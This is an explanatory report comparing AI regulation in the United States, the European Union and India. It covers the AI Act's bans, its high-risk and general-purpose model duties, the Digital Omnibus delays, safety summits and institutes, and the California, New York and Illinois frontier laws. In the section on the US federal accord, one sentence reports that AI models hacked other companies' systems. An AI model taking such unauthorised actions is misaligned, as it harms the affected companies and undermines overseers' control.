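# Competing AI regulation in the United States, the European Union and India: conflicts, costs and ways to cooperate

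## What are the competing approaches to AI regulation, and where did they come from?

AI regulation covers the laws, official guidance and public commitments that govern how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. The European Union passed one broad law, the AI Act, in 2024. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, but several states, including California and New York, have written their own rules for the most capable systems. India has relied mainly on principles and guidelines, backed by general laws that are not specific to AI.

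Largely the same companies have to follow these rules everywhere. A developer spends heavily to train a large AI model, which runs chatbots, coding tools and other products, and then sells access to it around the world. Few companies can build the most capable models, and most of them are American. In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments collected safety promises from 16 leading AI companies. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists nine with headquarters in the United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. None of the 16 is Indian, but India is a large market for these firms. Ajey Lele, a researcher writing in the Indian news site The Wire, put recent investment commitments there by Google, Microsoft and Amazon at $67.5 billion, and warned that such investors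 may expect accommodating policy in return.

A single AI model can therefore be subject to several sets of rules. A developer in San Francisco must publish a safety plan under California law and, from January 2027, report incidents to New York. It can choose whether to let the federal government test the model before release. If it sells in the European Union, it must also comply with the AI Act. If it sells in India, it is covered by a set of guidelines and the country's ordinary laws.

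### Divergence, incompatible rules and fragmentation

Regulatory divergence means that jurisdictions have different rules for the same activity, whether or not one company can satisfy them all. For example, California's law on frontier models, S.B. 53, gives a developer 15 days to report a serious safety incident, while New York's RAISE Act gives 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets both deadlines, except that California requires a report within 24 hours when someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The difference means more work for lawyers and a quicker internal process, but nobody has to change a model or leave a market because of it.

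Rules are incompatible when no single product or practice can satisfy them all, so a company must build separate versions or give up a market. Clear cases are harder to find, and this one is partly hypothetical. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from access to Mythos and Fable, two models made by Anthropic. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, mentions the directive. If a European regulator had ordered Anthropic to let the regulator's European staff inspect Fable while the directive applied, Anthropic could not have obeyed both without an exemption from one side.

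Regulatory fragmentation occurs when divergence splits markets, oversight or international norms into separate blocs. Siri AI, the new version of Apple's voice assistant, is an example of a split market. In a June 2026 press release, *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU*, Apple announced that it would not ship the assistant on iPhones and iPads in the EU, although European users would get it on Mac computers and the Vision Pro headset. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest digital platforms, and said regulators had rejected every proposal it made for supporting rival assistants safely. *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) reported that the European Commission had published a different account of who was holding the product back. By October Apple was also keeping a device, the HomeView, out of the EU, and AppleInsider's *Europe's clashing with Apple means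 no HomeView for the EU* (2026) called this the first time the dispute had affected hardware.

Whoever is to blame, Europeans have a different set of AI products from Americans. Laws that aren't specifically about AI, like the one in question, can keep an AI product out of a market as effectively as an AI law. These include rules on competition and personal data, most of which are older than the current generation of models.

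### Three distinctions

Much of the disagreement between the United States, the European Union and India is about whether AI rules should be binding, what they should apply to, and when they should take effect.

Companies that break a binding law face penalties, which S.B. 53 caps at $1 million per violation and which can reach $3 million for repeat violations in New York. Breaking a voluntary commitment puts a company's reputation at risk, and perhaps some goodwill in government. The EU combines voluntary and binding rules in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, its legal term for models that can do many different tasks and that other firms can build into their products. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties it covers come from the AI Act. Companies that decline to sign, as Meta did, must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit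 that evaluates frontier models.

Rules can also apply either to AI models or to their uses. S.B. 53 applies to the developers of frontier models, whatever their customers do with them. According to the law firm Freshfields, large developers' duties include publishing a framework for managing severe risks and issuing a report when they release a new model. Use rules apply when someone uses AI for a particular task, such as sorting job applications, and they can cover a small, old program as well as a new, powerful one. The AI Act contains both kinds. The choice affects who must comply, because a handful of developers can carry out model rules, whereas use rules also apply to banks, hospitals and employers.

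Approaches to regulation also differ in when they apply. Under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems (AI in listed sensitive areas such as hiring or credit, or in the safety components of regulated products), a provider must show that a system meets the legal requirements before placing it on the market, a process called conformity assessment. Under liability, the company releases the product on its own judgement, and a court makes it pay if someone suffers harm. Checking first makes most sense where the harm could be too large for any company to compensate. The advantage of liability is that officials don't have to guess in advance which products will turn out to be dangerous. Duties to report incidents fall in between, since they apply after release but can alert a regulator to a near miss before a disaster happens.

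| | Binding or voluntary | Models or uses | Before release or after harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Binding law, with a voluntary code as one way to show compliance | Both | Mostly before release, with incident reports afterwards |
| United States | Mostly voluntary at federal level; binding in some states | State frontier laws cover models; sector rules and other state laws cover uses | Voluntary federal testing before release; published plans and incident reports in some states; lawsuits after harm |
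| India | Mostly guidelines, alongside binding general law | Mostly uses | Mostly after harm |

Commentators often oversimplify these approaches as a rights-based EU, a market-led United States and a development-led India. The conformity assessment at the centre of the EU's high-risk rules comes from product safety law, which also covers toys and lifts, and European leaders now talk about investment at least as much as about rights. The US government issued a directive that cut foreigners off from two commercial models. Earlier in 2026, after Anthropic limited the release of Mythos because of its reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities, the White House also considered a form of government review before release. It settled in June for a voluntary scheme, as CSIS recounts. India has a binding data protection regime, which Lele urged it not to compromise for the sake of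 investors.

### From the OECD principles to the Paris summit

The United States, the European Union and India started from much the same principles. On 22 May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, including the United States, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has five principles: inclusive growth and well-being; respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. A month later the leaders of the G20, which includes India, welcomed a set of principles drawn from it. Neither set of principles is legally binding. The OECD's most lasting contribution may be its definition of an "AI system", which EU legislators adopted almost word for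 word in the AI Act. When OECD ministers revised the text in 2024, they added a call for jurisdictions to make their rules interoperable, because so many governments had begun to write their own.

Public alarm about AI rose sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and a year later Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States, India and China, signed the summit's declaration, as did the EU. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or accidental, from the most capable models, and were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also agreed, in the text that the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", which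 made the declaration easy to sign. Lele argues that the outcome was generic because governments arrived with their positions already settled, the EU attached to its draft AI Act and the United States to voluntary commitments. This seems right about rules, which the declaration left to each government, but the signatories did agree on which risks to worry about.

The follow-up summit in Seoul, in May 2024, drew fewer governments. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists only ten countries and the EU as joining the leaders' declaration, and neither India nor China is among them. The companies' promises mattered more than the declaration. The 16 signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments promised to publish safety frameworks, documents that set out which severe risks a developer tests for and how it limits them. Each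 company would set thresholds above which a risk is intolerable. If it could not keep a model below them, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

These promises were weak because the text provides no penalty for breaking them, and the companies chose their own thresholds, with outside "input". But California and New York have since written safety frameworks into law, and the EU's Code of Practice includes them too. Dan Hendrycks, then safety adviser to xAI, correctly predicted in Seoul that the voluntary commitments would help lay the groundwork for domestic regulation.

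The Paris summit of February 2025 had a different purpose from Bletchley, which had gathered about 100 people to discuss risk. France invited more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, renamed the event the AI Action Summit and used it to announce more than €109 billion of investment, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed the final statement, including China, the EU and India, which co-hosted the summit, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

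The statement that the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign was about "inclusive and sustainable" AI, including access for poorer countries, effects on jobs and environmental costs. Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) nevertheless presented the refusals as a rejection of AI safety in its headline. The American delegation reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism, diversity and the environment. The British objection was nearly the opposite, that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Some safety advocates wanted nobody to sign. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, called the draft vague and unambitious.

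Vice President JD Vance's speech is better evidence of American policy than the missing signature. Vance attacked "excessive regulation" and criticised two EU laws by name, the Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and the General Data Protection Regulation. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, who spoke next, also focused on opportunity and announced another €50 billion for European AI. By then the two sides disagreed more about whether European law should govern American companies, and less about how optimistic to be.

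### Institutes without "safety" in their names

On 14 February 2025, days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Britain had launched the institute, the first government body of its kind, around the time of the Bletchley summit. In a letter to Parliament, the technology secretary, Kyle (2025), said it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, which other parts of the department would handle. It would keep working on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would gain a new team on criminal misuse. Kyle also kept the safety researchers' main concern, that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

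Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, insisted that its focus had been on security from the start. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was "deeply concerned" by the change, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Both had a point, because the institute kept testing dangerous capabilities but stopped examining the harms that people most often encounter in everyday uses of AI.

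The American institute followed on 3 June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) kept the voluntary agreements with developers and the evaluations for national security risks, but limited the evaluations to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". These examples do not include loss of control over AI, a risk Kyle had been careful to retain. In 2026 CAISI expanded its testing through agreements to examine models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

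The summits changed more than the institutes did. Their agenda moved from risk towards investment and adoption, and India kept that focus when it hosted the next one, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. CAISI, which tests American models for dangerous capabilities, did gain one task that its predecessor lacked. It is now also responsible for representing American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

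## What does the EU's AI law require, and whom does it bind?

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in all 27 member states. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start on different dates, and in July 2026 the EU postponed some of the most important duties. Most duties depend on what an AI system is for. The Act bans a short list of uses, sets detailed requirements for high-risk uses, and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with certain kinds of AI. Most software that contains AI, such as a spam filter, falls into none of these groups. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models.

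The heaviest duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or model and puts it on the market under its own name. An organisation that uses an AI system in its work, such as a bank with a credit-scoring tool, is a deployer and has fewer duties.

### Banned uses

Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned eight AI practices, which are listed in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Two of the bans cover AI that causes significant harm by manipulating people or by exploiting their age, disability or poverty. Others prohibit predicting crime solely from someone's profile, building face databases by scraping photographs from the internet, and social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety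 reasons. Companies may not use biometric data to deduce a person's race, political opinions or sexual orientation.

The remaining ban, on live facial recognition by police in public places, has wide exceptions. Police may use it to look for missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. They need approval from a judge or an independent authority, but in an emergency they can start first and request approval within 24 hours.

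Two more bans took effect on 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and on those that produce child sexual abuse material. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added both bans and postponed the high-risk rules. It covers "nudifier" apps built for the purpose. It also covers a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it and its provider has no reasonable safeguards.

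### High-risk systems, step by step

An AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that EU law already requires an outside body to check, as with many medical devices. It is also high-risk if its provider intends it for certain uses in any of eight sensitive areas. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and law enforcement among them. The other two are migration and the administration of justice and democracy.

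A provider can keep its system out of the second category by showing that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that judgement and register the system in an EU database. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people. The Commission wanted to use the Omnibus to drop the registration duty, but Parliament and the member states refused, according to the law firm Cooley.

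The European Commission's *Employment* guidance gives software that ranks job applicants as an example of a high-risk system. From December 2027, a provider will have to set up a risk management process before selling a new ranking tool in the EU, and keep that process running for as long as the tool is in use. It must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in both normal use and foreseeable misuse, and reduce them through better design where it can. One obvious risk is that the tool marks women down because the employer's past recruits were mostly men. The provider must test for such problems against measures and thresholds it chose beforehand, and the remaining risk must be "acceptable". The Act sets no numerical limit for acceptable risk, which is one reason companies have been waiting for technical standards.

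Under the data governance rules, the provider must record where the training and test data came from, look for gaps and biases, and make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the tool will assess. For example, ten years of job applications to one Californian company would probably be unsuitable data for a tool that ranks nurses in Poland. Checking for bias can require information that data protection law normally restricts, such as ethnicity. The Act allows providers to use such information for this purpose where strictly necessary, but they must delete it afterwards.

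The provider must also write technical documentation that shows how the system works and how it meets each requirement, in enough detail for an authority to check. The system must keep automatic logs, and the employer must receive instructions that explain what the tool can and cannot do. The provider must design the tool so that a recruiter can understand its limits, overrule a ranking and stop the system. The employer must assign this oversight to someone with suitable training and authority. To counter the tendency to trust machines too much, the Act requires only that people be made aware of it, and a recruiter with 800 applications may still rarely overrule the ranking.

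Finally, the provider carries out the conformity assessment, signs a declaration that the system complies, and attaches the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. The provider of the hiring tool can do the assessment itself, without an outside assessor. Among the listed sensitive uses, only biometric systems can require an independent assessor, known as a notified body. AI inside a regulated product goes through the checks that already apply to that product, with the AI requirements added. Most hiring, credit and education tools will therefore get less outside scrutiny before release than the label "high-risk" suggests. How much they get afterwards depends largely on whether authorities ask for the documents and read them.

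The Act's transparency duties are much lighter and cover many more products. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), providers have had to ensure since 2 August 2026 that chatbots tell users they are talking to a machine and that AI-generated content carries a machine-readable mark. Organisations that publish deepfakes must label them. Providers whose generators were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks.

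### General-purpose models and systemic risk

Providers of general-purpose AI models have had their own duties since 2 August 2025, although they have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began. Every provider must adopt a policy on EU copyright law and publish a summary of the data used to train each model. Providers must also document their models for regulators and for companies that build products on them, but open-source models are mostly exempt from this documentation duty.

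The law adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. Their providers must assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the models against theft and test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that a computer performs.

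By a common rule of thumb, training a typical language model takes about six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same data would need about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above it.

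A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that a model will meet it, according to the copy of the Act published by the law firm Hannes Snellman. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the provider can then contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities don't justify it. This argument could become common because the Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, which keep improving.

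The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold, and it can consider how many people and businesses use the model. Without this power, equally capable models could fall outside the rule as better training methods reduce the computation they need. The Commission can also change the threshold. Computation is a crude measure of danger, but a company can calculate it before a model exists, whereas it can test the model's capabilities only afterwards.

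### The Code of Practice

The Act states the duties for general-purpose models in a few paragraphs, and the Code of Practice fills in the detail. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security; the safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Companies that sign that chapter commit to write a safety framework and to assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI.

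Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral were among the first to sign the code in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories.

Signing the code of practice makes less legal difference than one might expect from the dispute over it, because the duties come from the Act. A company that follows an official EU technical standard gets a "presumption of conformity", so a regulator who thinks it has broken the law must show why. The European Union's amending regulation states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and give no such presumption. Signatories can still rely on the code to demonstrate compliance if the Commission has assessed it as adequate, and the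 Commission considers their commitments when it sets a fine. A company that has not signed must persuade the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, that its own methods are adequate, a task for which Meta has the legal staff.

### Which foreign companies the Act binds

The Act covers anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are established, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 2*. A developer in California that sells German customers access to its model is therefore bound as a provider, as is a company in Bengaluru that sells its hiring software to a Dutch employer. Foreign providers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models must also appoint a representative in the EU whom the authorities can contact.

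The Act also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if the output of their AI system "is used in the Union", even when the system runs only in California or India. The European Commission's *Recital 22* page says this is meant to prevent European companies from avoiding the law by outsourcing. For example, a bank in Frankfurt might send job applications to a contractor in Bengaluru, which ranks them with an AI tool on its own computers and returns a shortlist. The Act covers the contractor even though the bank receives only a list of names.

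The reach of this rule is uncertain because the law words it in two ways. The recital, which explains the law but has no binding force of its own, refers to output that is "intended to be used" in the EU. The binding article doesn't require intent. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope Part 2* (2024), an article in the journal Data Protection Ireland, calls the difference material. It adds that the EU's data protection law is narrower, since it applies to foreign companies mainly when they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. If an Indian consultancy uses AI to write a report for a client in Mumbai, and the client forwards it to Paris, the consultancy might be covered under the article but not under the recital. The recital's version is more sensible, because a company can't comply with a law if it has no reason to think the law applies to it. Until a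 court decides, cautious companies will have to allow for the wider reading.

The rule on outputs covers AI systems but not general-purpose models, which come under the Act only when a provider places them on the EU market. The Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military or national security purposes, or to systems and models developed solely for scientific research. It also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. This exemption could limit the Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic.

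### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The high-risk rules for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the Omnibus that delayed the rules entered into force on 27 July 2026.

| | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
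| Commission's enforcement powers over those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, except that existing generators had until 2 December 2026 to mark content |
| Bans on non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

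The Omnibus also reduced some duties. It moved AI in machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the law on machinery by August 2028. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. Employers no longer have to ensure that staff have a sufficient understanding of AI, but they must take measures to support it. Relief for small businesses, such as simpler documentation, now extends to "small mid-caps", which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets.

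The main official reason for the delay was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards and many governments had not set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. An alliance of small digital companies had complained about both problems in an October 2025 report, summarised in MLex's *AI Act's enforcement is behind schedule, European Digital SME Alliance says* (2025). The alliance called for more effort to get everything ready by August 2026. EU legislators also cited competitiveness and a compliance burden "heavier than expected". Parliament backed its version of the delay by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*.

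Critics saw a retreat under pressure from industry. European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, called the Commission's wider package of digital reforms a major rollback of protections. The Commission was also partly to blame for the delay. The Act required it to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026 on which systems are high-risk, but it was still consulting on a draft in June, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*.

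The delay will also have effects long after December 2027, because the high-risk rules don't apply to systems already on the market when the rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same version for years without meeting the requirements. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline to comply, in August 2030. The postponement therefore gives companies another 16 months to launch exempt products. Software changes often, so many of these products will eventually lose the exemption, but providers will have a reason to describe each update as minor.

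Waiting for standards is reasonable where a company needs one to know how accurate or robust a system must be. The case for waiting is weaker for duties such as keeping logs or putting a trained person in charge, which the EU could have started on time. The Commission had proposed to link the start of the rules to the readiness of standards, but Parliament insisted on fixed dates. Fixed dates give companies certainty, but if the standards are late again, legislators will have to choose between enforcing the rules without them and delaying again.

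### Enforcement, fines and staff

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to correct a problem or reduce a risk. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini notes. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum would be €3 billion.

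The same limits apply to most breaches of the rules on AI systems. For banned practices, the maximum rises to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to the compliance guide *EU AI Act prohibited practices*. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts instead of the higher. The Omnibus extended this rule to small mid-caps, except for banned practices. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €150 million that neglects its duties for high-risk AI systems now risks a fine of at most €4.5 million instead of €15 million.

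National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the Omnibus made the AI Office solely responsible for two large categories. The first is systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. The second is AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. A German authority would therefore supervise a hiring tool that a German start-up built on an OpenAI model, while the AI Office would supervise the same tool if OpenAI built it. National authorities still supervise some sensitive areas, including policing, border control and finance.

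The AI Office can enter the premises of a company whose systems it supervises, copy its records, question staff and seal rooms. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate. But its inspectors may enter only premises in the EU. If a developer's engineers and computers are all in California, the Commission has to rely on fines and its power to restrict access to the European market.

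The AI Office probably lacks the staff to use these powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small, and cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pay is one obstacle to hiring. Recent vacancies offered between $55,000 and $120,000, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn seven figures. Slow recruitment procedures and citizenship requirements further reduce the number of candidates.

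Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the Commission was hiring more people as enforcement began. The Omnibus also requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office, but it sets no number and leaves the money to the EU's normal budget process. The Omnibus has also added hiring tools, chatbots and social media systems to the work of an office that was already short of specialists. The office can appoint outside experts and recover its costs from companies that break the rules, which may help. But few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most capable models, and AI companies want to hire the same people.

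### The missing liability law

Fines under the AI Act go to public budgets, so someone harmed by an AI system has to seek compensation under other laws. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make this easier. Under the directive, a court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system and, in some cases, presumed a link between the company's fault and what its system did. These provisions mattered because a rejected job applicant, for example, has almost no way to find out how a ranking tool works.

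The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement between Parliament and the member states. It did so in the same week as Vance's speech in Paris, which led some to suspect American pressure. Axel Voss, the German member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, called the withdrawal a strategic mistake. Consumer groups have asked the Commission for a new proposal.

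Supporters of the withdrawal can point to the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and lets people claim compensation without proving fault when a defect causes death, injury, or damage to property or data. It doesn't cover discrimination or the loss of a job offer, so an applicant rejected by a biased tool will still have to rely on national law, which differs between the 27 member states.

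## Who sets AI rules in the United States?

In the United States, the president, Congress and the states all make AI policy and often work against one another, whereas the EU put most of its AI rules into one law that applies in 27 countries. The president can instruct federal agencies and has persuaded developers to make voluntary promises. States can pass binding laws, and California, New York and Illinois have done so for developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. These are the only binding American rules written specifically for those developers. Congress could override them, a power known as preemption, but it has not passed any law on frontier models. Since July 2025 the White House has tried to discourage, challenge or replace such state rules.

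### The White House: pressure on states, promises from companies

An executive order binds federal agencies. It can't repeal a state law, and it can't create new duties for companies unless Congress has already given the president that power. The next president can revoke it. Donald Trump's AI policy consists mostly of executive orders, plus plans and agreements with even less legal force.

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House released in July 2025, opens with a call to remove "red tape and onerous regulation". As CSIS recounts, it recommended that federal agencies consider a state's regulatory climate when awarding discretionary AI funding. It also recommended that the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecoms and broadcasting, examine whether state AI rules interfere with its work. But the plan also called for research on controlling AI systems and for government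 testing of frontier models for national security risks, two goals that several state bills share.

An executive order of December 2025 increased the pressure on states by creating a task force to challenge their AI laws in court and outlining possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous AI laws". The order can't override state laws itself, but Congress can. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a light national framework that would override both existing and future state AI laws.

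On 2 June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed officials, Trump signed the next order, Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary scheme for giving the government access to new models before release. The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) explains that the National Security Agency, which handles signals intelligence, leads the programme and evaluates how well models can carry out cyberattacks. CAISI's testing agreements with five developers are separate and also voluntary.

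Developers can legally refuse to take part in these programmes, but refusing is risky because the government has other powers. Ten days after the order, it used export controls to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, calls this a de facto licensing regime.

On 29 September 2026 Trump and leading AI executives signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The signatories included the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk of xAI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Under the accord's four voluntary steps, each company promises, among other things, to set up "robust internal controls" and to work with an independent external auditor who assesses whether the controls are effective.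 A committee of the company's board must then evaluate the reports of its internal and external auditors.

The accord contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and according to its text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. The companies were already doing some of what they promised. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned placing "so much faith in self-policing" after AI models had hacked other companies' systems that summer. The audits could still be useful, because an auditor inside a company can see what its published documents leave out. Their usefulness depends largely on who chooses and pays the auditor, and on whether anyone besides the company's board reads the report.

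Trump then announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). It has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The deadline makes the promise easier to check but doesn't make it law.

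### Binding laws in three states

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, S.B. 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a dangerous model down completely and placed duties on companies that supply computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after strong industry opposition. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, then introduced a much lighter bill, S.B. 53, which Newsom signed a year later. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois followed in 2026 with S.B. 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. None of these three later laws requires developers to be able to shut a model down completely.

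All three laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, just above the threshold. The heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A bank or hospital that only uses such a model has no duties under these laws.

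Besides release reports and incident reports, large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model poses a catastrophic risk and how they protect the model from theft. The laws define catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than about 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. They therefore don't cover a hiring tool that treats thousands of applicants unfairly, although other state laws may.

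The laws differ mainly in their deadlines, audits and fines, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* and CSIS show.

| | California S.B. 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois S.B. 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used outside evaluators | Optional, with the same disclosure | Required |
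| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |

S.B. 53 has been in force since January 2026. California's attorney general can seek a fine from a large developer that publishes no framework or breaks the promises in the one it publishes. But the state has no realistic way to demand a better framework. Bullock cites xAI, which complies with a document that describes its practices in cursory, general terms. A company that promises less is less likely to break a promise and be fined, so the law may reward the least informative frameworks.

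New York's RAISE Act lets the state's Department of Financial Services write more detailed rules, which could address this problem by setting a minimum standard for frameworks. But Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise software companies in California as closely as the federal Commerce Department could.

Illinois chose outside audits, which legislators in California and New York had considered but removed from their bills. Its law, S.B. 315, requires auditors to show "demonstrated competence" and follow generally accepted standards, but few such standards exist yet for auditing frontier AI, and the law gives no agency explicit power to write them. The company also pays its auditor. Bullock expects auditors to compete by causing their customers the least trouble, with only the uncertain threat of lawsuits to discourage them from approving companies without proper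 scrutiny.

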